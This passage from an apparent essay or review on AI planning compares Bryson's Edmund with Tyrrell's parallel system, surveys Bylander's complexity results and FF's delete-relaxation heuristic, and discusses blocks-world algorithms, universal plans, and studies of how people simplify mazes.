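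Tyrrell tested five control systems and judged one of them nearly optimal. In that system, hundreds of connected nodes continuously weigh every need and opportunity, and the animal takes the action with the most total support. This allows compromises that serve several needs at once. Bryson's system, Edmund, monitors for urgent events but otherwise follows one branch of a hierarchy of ready-made plans. An animal controlled by Edmund doesn't consider nearby food while it is fleeing a predator.

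Bryson began with an animal that pursued only mates. On average it lived for less than half a day, but it mated slightly more than twice, already beating one of the systems that Tyrrell had tested. She then added other behaviours, watched the animal for mistakes, and tried random settings of six thresholds in 4,400 runs. The final versions produced these average scores:

| World | Edmund | Parallel system | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel system, scarce food |
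|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Noisier navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original food supply, Edmund won in three of the four worlds and lost clearly in the other. Across all four, Edmund averaged 8.5 and the parallel system 8.3, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When food was scarce, Edmund averaged 8.3 and the parallel system 6.1, and Edmund's overall advantage was significant. Edmund was also much simpler, with 7 prioritised plans and 23 short action sequences, compared with 339 nodes and 264 weights in the parallel system.

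Bryson tuned Edmund in the same simulator she used for the final scores, and she acknowledges that having a target to beat was an advantage. The scarce-food worlds are a somewhat better test, though they differ from the original worlds only in the food supply. More importantly for planning, neither animal looked ahead, so the experiment can't show how much an animal would gain from predicting its next few moves. It does support ignoring some information while acting. The simulator also made the task easier by giving both animals a remembered direction to their den and to recently seen food and water.

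### Why designers limit search

A common reason for limiting search is that the world can change while the agent is planning. As a simple model, suppose changes that would spoil a plan happen at random, once a minute on average. The chance that none happens during t minutes of planning is e^(−t), which is 61% for half a minute and 5% for three minutes. Gat writes that when a robot continues with a plan after one step has gone wrong, the researchers end up running after it to press the emergency stop button.

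This reason has weakened since the 1990s because computers are much faster. Gat wrote that a planner could in principle go in the bottom layer if it were fast enough for its environment, but that nobody had built one for realistic settings. Searching a map the size of Alfred's maze would now take negligible time. But when a search grows exponentially with depth, faster hardware adds only a few steps of lookahead.

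Incomplete models are a more lasting problem. Georgeff and Lansky point out that a driver going to the airport can't decide on every lane change before leaving home, because much of the information needed is available only on the road. Planning those details earlier would waste effort even with unlimited computing power. But an agent can't postpone every decision, since the driver still has to choose a departure time before seeing the traffic.

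Designers also limit search because repeating it is wasteful. Soar's chunks and PRS's library both replace a search with a stored answer, but checking a large collection of stored answers takes time too. In the 1980s, Steven Minton found that the rules learned by the planning system PRODIGY could slow it down, because it had to check them all so often. His version kept a rule only if it was likely to save more time than checking it took. Laird reports that in Soar the gains from chunking are much larger than its overhead.

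### What a full planner gains

Now suppose the kitchen door locks whenever it closes, and opening it from either side takes a key that hangs in the office. Someone has left the door open. A robot that simply approaches the cup will go in, let the door close behind it, and be trapped. Rules learned from ordinary doors wouldn't help, and the robot might not get a second chance to learn. A planner that predicts the whole trip would get the key first, if its model includes the lock.

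PRODIGY, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, belongs to this tradition. It works backwards from its goals by means-ends analysis and searches for a complete plan before acting. It can therefore detect that one step would undo another, or that two goals need the same tool, while it can still reorder the steps. Its learned rules guide the search, whereas a chunk in Soar can make the search unnecessary.

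Bonasso and colleagues kept a planner in 3T for similar reasons. They argue that a sequencer handles routine jobs well but is poor at allocating resources and predicting how a task's failure would affect everything else. Their planner can assign two robots to carry a bulky object together, and it can add steps to a plan to stop another agent from spoiling it. They also thought nobody could write procedures in advance for every situation a robot might meet.

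MIDCA, a more recent architecture, includes a planner. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, it normally takes its next action from a planned sequence if it has one, while a different mechanism adopts new goals as priorities change. It also has a separate component for reasoning about its own reasoning, which Soar does with its ordinary cycle. An explicit plan is useful because it records what the agent expects to happen. If the agent expected an open door and finds it closed, it can look for the cause and perhaps adopt a new goal, such as finding out who has the key.

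## How hard is planning, and when is greedy search enough?

A robot with a planner can fetch the key before it goes through the self-locking kitchen door, but only if the planner finishes in time. Complexity theory addresses how long planning can take by studying how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### The worst case

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists for a given start state, set of operators and goal is PSPACE-complete, even for a planner with an exact model of the world. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest of these, so a polynomial-time method for one, meaning a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would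 give a polynomial-time method for all of PSPACE. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Planning is hard partly because plans can be enormously long. For example, suppose a row of lamps starts with every lamp off, and each lamp has its own switch. A switch works only if its own lamp is off and every lamp to its right is on. It then turns its own lamp on and all the lamps to its right off. The goal is to have every lamp on. Only one switch works at any moment, so the lamps go through the binary numbers in order, with no shortcuts. Three lamps take seven moves, and thirty take 1,073,741,823.

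A program can find out whether such a plan exists without writing it down. To check whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. Each level halves the length, so with thirty facts the program has to remember only about thirty halfway states at once. But it may have to try a billion states at each level, so it needs very little memory but an enormous amount of time.

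The other part of Bylander's proof turns a machine's computations into planning problems. One fact can record that a memory cell holds a particular symbol, and another that the machine is about to read that cell. Three operators then imitate one step of the machine, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. Any computation that fits in a modest memory becomes a planning problem of modest size. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly answer any question that such a computation can answer, including questions unrelated to acting in the world.

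Bylander then restricted the operators to see when planning gets easier. In the table, a positive precondition requires a fact to be true, and a positive effect makes a fact true. NP-complete problems are probably easier than PSPACE-complete ones because a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though nobody knows a fast way to find one.

| Restriction on the operators | Deciding whether a plan exists |
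|---|---|
| At most two preconditions and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| One effect, any number of preconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Positive effects only | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions only, one effect | Polynomial |
| One precondition, a fixed number of goals | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |
| Positive preconditions and positive effects only | Polynomial |

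If operators can only make facts true, no plan needs more steps than there are facts, because every useful step adds at least one fact and no step removes any. Choosing the steps can still be hard, because making one fact true may block an operator that needs it to be false. If preconditions also only require facts to be true, applying an operator can do no harm, so the planner can apply every operator it can until the goal holds.

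Most of the restrictions are too severe for realistic tasks. The operators of Rob, the coffee robot, fit in the first row of the table, since picking up coffee has two preconditions and one effect, and handing it over has two of each. Operators of this form allow the hardest planning problems, but fetching coffee is trivial, so the form of the operators is a weak indicator of how hard a particular task is.

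Researchers still don't know exactly which restrictions make planning easier. Bylander suspected that it would get easier if operators had one effect and a small fixed number of preconditions. Jonsson and colleagues later proved him wrong for two preconditions, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. With one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, but nobody knows whether it is harder. If the shortest plans never get very long, this kind of planning is in NP, and so no harder. Edelkamp and colleagues showed by computer that with six facts, and therefore 64 states, no shortest plan under this restriction is longer than 39 actions.

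Bylander also argued that an intractable theory can't explain intelligence, because no intelligent creature has time for an intractable computation. This only partly supports the Psi hypothesis. It implies that an animal's planning must take little computation, but such planning could still often fail.

His theorems also apply to every kind of planner, including hierarchical and reactive ones. An architecture can't avoid them by replacing search with rules if the rules have to work in every case. But few agents need a method that works in every case. Geffner points out that the worst-case results rule out only a planner that is efficient on every problem from every domain. A planner can still be efficient on infinitely many problems, including some from domains its programmers never saw.

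### Any plan, or the shortest one

A thirsty agent needs a route to water, but it usually doesn't matter much if the route is slightly too long. Finding some plan can be far easier than finding the shortest one, and block stacking is the standard example.

An agent can handle any number of blocks, if the table is large enough, by putting them all on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and the planning takes almost no computation. But the plan can have far more moves than necessary. Suppose the goal is a tower of 100 blocks, and 99 of them are already in place with the last one beside them. Dismantling and rebuilding the tower takes 197 moves instead of the one needed.

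Gupta and Nau avoid this waste by leaving well-placed blocks alone. A block is well placed if its position, and the position of everything beneath it, agrees with the goal. Their algorithm repeats these steps until it reaches the goal:

1. If some clear block can go straight onto the well-placed block where it belongs, move it there.
2. Otherwise, if the goal doesn't require some badly placed clear block to stand on another block, move it to the table.
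3. Otherwise, move any badly placed clear block to the table.

This plan never moves a well-placed block and moves each badly placed block at most twice. Any plan must move each badly placed block at least once, so this one is at most twice as long as the shortest.

Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. The conflict in the three-blocks problem is not the cause, since the algorithm solves that problem in the minimum three moves. A simple deadlock occurs when A is on C, B is on D, and the agent has to swap A and B. Neither can go straight to its new place, so one of them must wait on the table. Either choice gives an equally short plan here, but when many deadlocks overlap, the choice of which blocks to put on the table affects the length of the plan. In one of their examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three deadlocks, while every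 other available move resolves two. Choosing that move leads to a plan of at least 16 moves, but the shortest plan has 15.

One extra move in 16 makes a plan only slightly longer. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux describe programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a second and produce plans that are, on average, well below twice the minimum length. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, but they report in *Blocks World* that their program for doing so works well with up to about 150 blocks.

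A small change to the rules can remove the easy solution. If the table has room for only a few blocks, finding some plan is still easy. But if the blocks also come in different sizes, and a large one can't stand on a small one, the agent may face the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. Moving ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, whatever planner the agent uses, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number. Limited space and objects of different sizes are common, but a person who runs out of space in a kitchen can usually clear another surface.

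### Ignoring what actions undo

The easiest case in Bylander's table, where actions never make a fact false, is the basis of a very successful heuristic. To estimate the distance from a state to the goal, a planner can simplify the problem to this case by replacing every delete list Del(a) with an empty list, then count the steps in a plan that solves it. Planning researchers call the simplified problem the delete relaxation and its solution a relaxed plan. The length of the shortest relaxed plan from state s is h⁺(s).

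In the relaxed world, when Rob drives from the shop to the office, he arrives at the office but is also still at the shop. When the agent puts block B on C, B is also still on the table, and C still has a free top. Relaxed plans usually wouldn't work in reality, but their length is often a good guide to the real distance to the goal.

The three-blocks problem, which defeated the hill-climber that counted unmet goals, shows the difference. C stands on A, B stands on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The planner works out the estimate in rounds:

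1. At the start it can move C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. It adds the results of all three moves to the facts it already has. B is now on C, and A has a free top.
2. With A free, it can move A onto B. Both goals now hold.
3. It works backwards to find which of these moves it needed. A had to go onto B, which required C to leave A first, and B had to go onto C. That makes three moves, so the estimate is 3.

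After the first round, C was on B and B was on C at the same time, which is impossible, but the estimate of 3 is exactly right. The estimates after each possible first move are:

| Situation | Relaxed estimate | Moves really needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| After moving C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| After moving C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| After moving B onto C | 3 | 4 |

Only moving C to the table lowers the estimate, so the strict hill-climber moves it there. It then puts B on C, which lowers the estimate to 1, and A on B, which lowers it to 0. Geffner uses the same puzzle with different letters in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition* and notes that a planner with this heuristic solves it without search.

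The five-line algorithm is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from the heuristic, which accounts for the fact that putting B on C buries A even deeper. To compute the heuristic, the planner has to solve a simplified planning problem for every state it considers. A greedy planner of this kind looks only one real step ahead, but its estimates are based on relaxed plans that may be dozens of steps long.

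The heuristic is useful because the planner can solve the simplified problem quickly. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, but finding a reasonably short one takes only polynomial time. The planner also derives the heuristic from the operators, so nobody has to design one for each new task. By contrast, the textbook's estimate for Rob, which adds three steps to the distance to the shop, came from a person who had already worked out how to deliver coffee.

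### Hill-climbing that searches when it gets stuck

FF, short for Fast-Forward, is a planner that uses this heuristic. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, describe how it works. At an international planning competition in 2000, FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners. Its main algorithm is enforced hill-climbing:

1. Estimate the distance from the present state to the goal. If it is zero, stop.
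2. Examine all the states that are one action away, then all those two actions away, and so on, until one has a lower estimate than the present state.
3. If there is no such state, give up.
4. Add the path to that state to the plan, and continue from there.

If one of the neighbouring states looks better, FF behaves much like an ordinary hill-climber. On a plateau or at a local optimum, it searches exhaustively, but only until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It does this search in its model, before any action is executed.

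The extra search can make up for a bad heuristic. Suppose FF only counted unmet goals in the three-blocks problem. It would still put B on C first, as the ordinary hill-climber did, but it would then search further and find a state four moves later that meets both goals. The plan would have five moves instead of three.

If the task has no dead ends, enforced hill-climbing always succeeds. The goal can then be reached from any state the search reaches, and its estimate is zero, so the search in line 2 will find the goal if it doesn't find another improvement first. But Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so FF runs enforced hill-climbing without checking for dead ends first. If that fails, it starts again with best-first search, which keeps all the alternatives and always continues from the most promising one. Hoffmann and Nebel also tried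 restarting enforced hill-climbing with some random choices, but the restarts ran into the same problems as the first attempt.

FF saves more work by using the contents of the relaxed plan to identify promising moves. It ignores all other moves unless it has to fall back on best-first search. Hoffmann and Nebel report that ignoring these moves is crucial to FF's speed in many domains.

### Which tasks suit greedy search

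In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011, first published in 2005), Hoffmann investigated why this approach had been so successful. He studied thirty domains commonly used as planning benchmarks. A domain is a family of tasks with the same operators, such as delivering any number of parcels with any number of trucks. For each domain, he tried to prove what a greedy planner would encounter if it used exact h⁺ values.

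The crucial question is how far a planner may have to search before its estimate improves. If this distance has a fixed limit, however large the task, enforced hill-climbing takes polynomial time. Hoffmann's results form a series of increasingly strong conditions:

| Condition | Domains out of 30 |
|---|---|
| There are no dead ends, or the heuristic detects them all | 24 |
| There is also a fixed limit on the distance out of any local optimum | 17 |
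| There is also a fixed limit on the distance across any plateau | 12 |

In 13 of the 17 domains in the second row, there are no local optima at all.

The 12 domains in the last row include carrying balls between two rooms, taking cars across a river by ferry, delivering parcels by truck and plane, and replacing flat tyres. In the parcel and ferry domains, a better state is never more than two actions away. With ten actions available at each step, FF would need at most 110 evaluations to find an improvement. FF's estimates only approximate h⁺, but it performed very well in 11 of the 12 domains. The exception was a domain about processes that block each other, for which Hoffmann could only prove a limit of 31 steps. Searching exhaustively to that depth is impractical, even though it counts as polynomial.

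Greedy search can be slow even when there are no local optima, as in the Towers of Hanoi. Every move can be undone, so there are no dead ends, and h⁺ never leads the planner into a local optimum. But h⁺ is just the number of discs that haven't reached their final position, so it gives the planner no guidance until the largest disc gets there, which takes exponentially many moves.

In six domains, greedy search can run into dead ends that its estimate doesn't detect. In one of them, Mystery, trucks make deliveries, and each trip uses fuel from a supply at its starting point that can't be refilled. Relaxed trips don't use up fuel, so the estimate can still make the goal look reachable after the real fuel has run out. In another domain, two planes at an airport can block each other permanently, but in the relaxed problem they can pass through each other.

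Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, is full of similar traps, because the worker can't pull a box back. Suppose two boxes are against a wall that runs the full width of the room, and only one marked square lies along that wall. The worker can never push either box away from the wall, so the puzzle is lost. In the relaxed problem, a square stays free after a box has moved onto it, so both boxes can end up on the same marked square. The estimate is therefore finite, and a greedy planner doesn't rule out this position. Sokoban later became a common test for neural networks that seem to learn to plan.

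### Measuring how much a planner must keep track of

A planner can also search for novelty instead of estimating the distance to the goal. It explores states in order of their distance from the start, but discards every state that contains nothing new. In the simplest version, a state counts as new only if it makes some fact true for the first time. In the next version, a new combination of two facts is enough, and so on. In 2012, Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner used this kind of search to define the width of a task, which is roughly the size of the combinations the planner has to track to find a shortest plan.

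Suppose Rob starts in Sam's office. A planner that tracks single facts sends him to the coffee shop and has him pick up coffee, because each step makes a new fact true. But when he returns to the office with the coffee, no single fact is new, since he has been in the office before and already had coffee at the shop. The planner discards this state and never delivers the coffee. A planner that tracks pairs of facts keeps the state, because Rob has not been in the office with coffee before. Delivering coffee therefore has width 2, while going to the shop has width 1.

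The amount of search needed depends heavily on the width. With 100 facts, there are more than 10^30 possible states, but a search that tracks single facts keeps at most 100 states, and one that tracks pairs keeps at most about 5,000. Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard benchmark problems into versions with one goal each and found that tracking single facts or pairs was enough for nearly nine in ten of these versions.

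That is striking support for the idea that planning is often simple, but measuring one goal at a time leaves out conflicts between goals. If we split the three-blocks problem this way, putting A on B takes two moves and putting B on C takes one. Both are easy, but the split removes the conflict between them, which was the only thing that made the puzzle interesting. This objection is weaker against Psi theory, where one motive controls behavior at a time. But even a single motive may require several things to be true together, as when an engine needs to reach water with enough fuel left to get back.

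Jendrik Seipp and colleagues introduced another measure in 2016, based on how complex a heuristic must be for greedy descent to reach the goal from every solvable state. They considered heuristics that add up weights for the facts, or combinations of facts, that hold in a state. A task's correlation complexity is the number of facts in the largest combination that such a heuristic needs for greedy descent to reach the goal and avoid dead ends.

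For the three-blocks problem, a score that adds up weights for single facts isn't enough. Moving B from the table onto C changes the same facts whether C is on the table or on A, so it must change the score by the same amount. If the move improves the score, the planner gets stuck when C is on A, because its only next move is to take B off again. If the move doesn't improve the score, a planner that starts with all three blocks on the table can't reach the goal by steady improvement. Moving B onto A first doesn't help, because the two moves together change the score by the same amount as the direct move.

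Weights for pairs solve the problem. The following score gives each block some penalty points:

| Block | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On B, with B on C | On the table | Anywhere else |
| B | On C, with C on the table | On the table | Anywhere else |
| C | On the table | Anywhere else | (never) |

The starting position scores 3. Moving C to the table lowers the score to 2, while putting B on C raises it to 4. Each of the 12 arrangements other than the goal has at least one move that lowers the score, so a hill-climber that accepts only such moves always reaches the goal. The correlation complexity of this puzzle is therefore 2.

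Width and correlation complexity both measure how many facts a planner has to consider together, but correlation complexity only shows that a simple enough heuristic exists. Finding the heuristic's weights may be hard. Someone who had never solved the puzzle would have trouble writing down the table above.

### One rule for every problem of a kind

Once someone has found a good rule for a family of tasks, an agent may never need to search in that family again. Planning researchers call a rule a general policy if it solves every task in the family, however many objects the task involves. Gupta and Nau's three steps are a general policy for stacking blocks.

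Geffner describes a policy that a planner found automatically. A marker starts at the lower left of a picture of block towers, and the agent has to move it onto a green block without knowing where the green blocks are. The agent can see only what is directly under the marker. The policy is to move up until the blocks end, go back down to the table, move one step to the right, and repeat until the marker is on a green block. The agent needs to remember only whether it is on its way up or down. A standard planner produced this policy after a program translated the task, including the agent's uncertainty, into an ordinary planning problem. The policy works for any number of blocks in any arrangement, so the agent doesn't need to search again when the blocks change.

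General policies have limits too. Finding a shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, and an agent with a policy that always chose the next move of a shortest plan could find the whole plan by following it. No such policy can run in polynomial time unless P = NP. An agent that meets a new kind of task also has to identify which family the task belongs to, or learn a new policy, before it can act this way.

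### Are benchmarks like the real world?

Researchers chose or invented the benchmark tasks, so the tasks' structure may reflect those choices more than the world. Hoffmann and Nebel wrote that almost none of the existing benchmarks was particularly hard, and that a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time in almost all of the domains. They had developed their planner, FF, on examples from eight domains, and they acknowledged that this biased it towards those domains.

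This bias can't explain everything. FF did well in the competitions, which test planners on domains their authors haven't seen. Hoffmann also writes that he and Nebel invented enforced hill-climbing before they understood what the benchmarks had in common, and that he was surprised by how well the benchmarks' structure suited it.

But the newer benchmarks in his study were less favourable. Five of the thirty domains came from a 2004 competition, and three of these model real engineering tasks: directing airport traffic, pumping oil products through pipelines, and restoring power in a damaged electricity network. None of the three is among the 12 easy domains. FF did fairly well on the airport problems that the competition used, but the pipeline and electricity problems were among the most difficult for it. The easy domains look more like errands, such as carrying things between rooms or changing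 a tyre. This is weak evidence for the Psi hypothesis, because the thirty domains were not a random sample of the things that people or animals have to do.

Classical planning, the kind in all these benchmarks, also assumes an exact model. Uncertainty can make planning much harder, but a simple planner may still cope. Geffner notes that the winner of the first competition for planning under uncertainty was a classical planner that ignored the uncertainty and made a new plan whenever something unexpected happened. He says this approach is unsuitable when the agent can't recover from a failure or can't see what state it is in. He thinks such cases may be exceptions in everyday planning, but gives no data. Even rare cases can matter, because an animal may die the first time it misjudges a cliff or a predator.

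FF's success also gives Psi only limited support. FF works out which actions are still missing, including every stretch of road on the way to the water, while Psi mostly relies on resemblance to the goal. The benchmark results therefore support greedy search with a heuristic that draws on a good causal model, but they don't measure how well greedy search would do with resemblance instead.

Geffner suggests that people may have something like the better heuristic. Emotions and gut feelings seem to guide us when there are too many options to consider, and he proposes that the brain might compute them from a simplified model of the situation, the way a planner computes its estimates. This would also explain why people often can't say where their hunches come from, since the simplified model might contain impossible things, such as an object in two places at once. The idea would fit Psi theory,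 but Geffner offers it as a possible explanation and reports no experiment testing it in people.

The same task can be easy or hard for a greedy planner, depending on how it is described. Hoffmann's study included two versions of block stacking. In one, a single action moves a block from one place to another, and there are no local optima under h⁺. In the other, a robot arm picks the block up and puts it down in separate actions, which creates local optima that can take arbitrarily many steps to escape.

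Suppose the arm is holding C, and B is on A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The right first move is to put C on the table, but this raises the estimate from 3 to 4. In the relaxed problem, B stays free even after C is on top of it, so the arm can put C on B immediately and move B to the table afterwards. A greedy planner will also start by putting C on B, and then it can only pick C up again.

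FF is much faster on the version without the arm. Hoffmann doesn't draw a general lesson from this, partly because plans in that version are also half as long. But both versions describe the same physical problem, and whoever wrote the operators chose which version the planner had to solve.

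## How much of the difficulty does a good representation remove?

The Psi hypothesis applies only if the agent already perceives its situation in the right way. If a task's description can determine whether a greedy planner succeeds, this condition may matter more than the hypothesis's claim about planning.

### An ant on a beach

Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, gave a well-known version of this idea in *The Psychology of Thinking*. An ant walking home across a beach climbs a steep slope at an angle and goes around a pebble. Its path is winding and hard to describe because the beach is complicated. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon thought a machine of the same size, with similar senses and a few simple rules, might behave much like the ant.

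He then proposed that a person, too, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of a person's behaviour over time reflects the environment.

Simon limited his claim to thinking, although he believed it held for the whole person. He also counted a person's memory as part of the environment. This is a large concession, because most of what distinguishes a chess master from a beginner is in memory and so counts as environment. Simon accepted this, and wrote that apart from a few built-in limits, everything in human thinking is learned. His claim is that the basic machinery of thought is simple, which leaves open how much an agent has to learn before that machinery works well.

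The ant is also not a very good planner. Simon mentions that it is easy to trap it into deep detours.

### A response for every situation

A simple agent that can rely on its environment could perhaps do without planning and just store the right response to everything it might perceive. Marcel Schoppers called such a collection of responses a universal plan. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that a universal plan would take far too much space to store.

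He compares the number of universal plans with the number of circuits that could store them. An agent with n yes-or-no sensors can be in 2^n situations. If it has a actions, each of which it can take or not take, there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. If the circuits are built from two-input gates, there are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate, so there are at most 16^g (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with g gates. Most universal plans therefore need a circuit with enough gates that there are about as many possible circuits as plans. For a robot that only decides whether or not to act, that means about 20 million gates with 30 sensors, and about 7 × 10^27 with 100.

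Ginsberg's example was a set of nine blocks that an agent must stack to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 362,880 possible arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. Nils Nilsson had found a compact universal plan for this task, but he gave his agent sensors that detected how much of "fruitcake" was already in place and which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that the plan was then easy to write. He pointed out that, in the extreme case, a sensor could report "You should take action 1 now."

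### How Blockhead spells "fruitcake"

Chapman (1989) answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a program called Blockhead, which he wrote in a day. It solves a slightly more general problem, copying any stack of labelled blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which can stand in 45! (about 10^56) arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its decision-making part is a circuit with only 152 gates.

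The circuit has no list of where the blocks are. It works through a visual system that places a few markers on the picture. The visual system can move one marker to another, move a marker a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or find a point with given properties, such as a block labelled "e". It reports whether each marker is on a block, the table or empty space, what the label is, and whether two markers are in the same place. Blockhead copies a stack as follows:

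| Task | What the visual system does | What the circuit receives |
|---|---|---|
| Find the stack to copy | Finds any block, moves the marker down to the table and back up one block, then jumps right until there is nothing further | A marker at the bottom of the rightmost stack |
| Find a matching block | Reads the marked label and finds a block with the same label | A second marker, on the block to use |
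| Check for blocks on top | Moves a third marker up from that block into empty space, then down one | Whether the second and third markers coincide |
| Clear the block | Keeps another marker on the table | A place to put the top block; the check then repeats |
| Place the block | Keeps a marker where the next block of the copy belongs | The destination |
| Continue | Moves the first marker up one block | The next label, or empty space if the copy is complete |

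The circuit never compares alternative sequences of moves, but it would still avoid the trap in the three-blocks problem. Given a finished tower to copy, it would move C to the table, then add B and then A, which is the shortest solution. It would do this because Chapman designed it to build from the bottom up, and that rule is most of what a planner has to discover in this puzzle.

The visual system also does a lot of searching, since it has to find a block labelled "e" among 45 blocks, even if this counts as one operation. Chapman's program read the blocks' positions directly from the simulated world, so it didn't have to recognise them in an image. He wrote that the visual system leaves out most of the interesting problems of vision, such as telling where one object ends and another begins.

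The hard part of block stacking is finding the shortest plan. Blockhead doesn't look for it and puts every unwanted block on the table, so 10^56 also isn't a good measure of how hard the task is.

Still, Chapman's visual system is less likely than Nilsson's sensors to have the answer built in. It is a small part of the visual system he and Philip Agre had built for Pengi, a program that plays a video game about a penguin and some bees. Operations that are useful both in that game and in stacking blocks can't simply contain the answer to one of them, whereas a sensor that detects which block to move first is useful for very little besides stacking blocks.

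### Structure helps, but not always

Chapman's first objection was that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure. Many combinations of sensor readings never occur, and an agent can treat many others alike. He pointed out that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image takes exponentially more computation as the number of pixels grows. His second objection was that Blockhead has a little memory, in the positions of its markers, so it can respond differently to the same picture at different moments, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's definition can't do.

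Ginsberg doubted that everyday tasks have enough structure of this kind. Suppose you are stacking two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. You might carry both blocks together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on whose baby it is, which no one would think to include in a description of a block-stacking problem. Ginsberg had no objection to preparing responses for every reasonably likely situation, but he objected to relying on them when something unlikely happens.

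The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended stored reactions as a way to save time by using more memory. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. An agent that uses the second kind still depends on a planner, but the planner runs beforehand.

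*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) showed that for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be at once compact, quick to use, and able to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem, doesn't collapse to one of its lower levels. The result holds even when the problems' structure is restricted so that actions never make a fact false and have at most two preconditions.

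The task becomes trivial if either the size limit or the time limit is removed. Without the size limit, an agent can quickly look up the best action for any state in an enormous table. Without the time limit, a small program can run a full planner before every step and carry out only the first action of the plan. In these families, no compact way of processing the sensor readings can make every decision quick. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a proof by Bart Selman, which rests on a similar assumption, that the same is true of block stacking if the agent must always follow a shortest plan.

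### Simple rules need elaborate perception

Some researchers had presented Brooks's robots and programs like Pengi and Blockhead as evidence that everyday action needs no symbols and little or no planning. Vera and Simon (1993) replied in *Situated Action* that all these systems use symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that can stand for something, so Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol even though it refers to different bees at different times. By that definition they are right, but calling these patterns symbols doesn't make the agent's task any harder or easier.

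In their account of perception, a driver could follow the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left", which requires no planning. The rule is simple because an elaborate perceptual process has already turned the patterns of light on the driver's retina into the description "curving road". Programmers had managed to imitate that process only with great difficulty.

Vera and Simon's program for the Towers of Hanoi shows how much of the difficulty a good representation can remove. The program looks for the largest disc that isn't yet on the goal peg. If it can move that disc there, it does. Otherwise, it looks for the largest disc in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until some move is possible. After the move, it checks the discs again and repeats the procedure. It keeps no plan, and if someone rearranges the discs, it carries on from the new position.

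An agent that notices "the largest disc in the way" has guidance that a count of misplaced discs doesn't provide. Each decision becomes easy, but the solution is no shorter. Someone also has to discover that this is the disc to look for. Vera and Simon say that beginners often use variants of this strategy, and that with practice people tend to switch to planning moves of whole stacks.

Relying on what is visible also has risks. Vera and Simon cite a study by Jill Larkin, who recorded 100 errors people made while brewing coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

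### What people leave out of a maze

So far, a programmer has chosen what the agent perceives. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, investigated whether people choose for themselves. They call a simplified picture of a task a construal. In their mazes, a construal c is the set of obstacles that a person takes into account, and its value is

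VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step in the maze subtracts one point.

Suppose the best route takes 14 steps, and a single obstacle, A, blocks a shortcut. Someone who ignores A will plan to go straight through it and get stuck. Someone who considers only A will find the 14-step route, for a value of −14 − 1 = −15, losing one point for each step and one for each obstacle considered. Considering all seven obstacles gives the same route but a value of −21. An obstacle is worth including only if it saves more than one step. A blog post about the research, also called *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, gives a simple test, which is whether the best route would change if the obstacle weren't there.

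In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles and a cross-shaped wall in the middle. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider.

The planning experiments had 825 participants in total. In some versions, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the route in advance. In others, people had to remember which of two positions an obstacle had been in, or could see an obstacle only while pointing at it with the mouse. Some mazes had obstacles that affected the best route but were far from it. The model predicted people's responses in every version.

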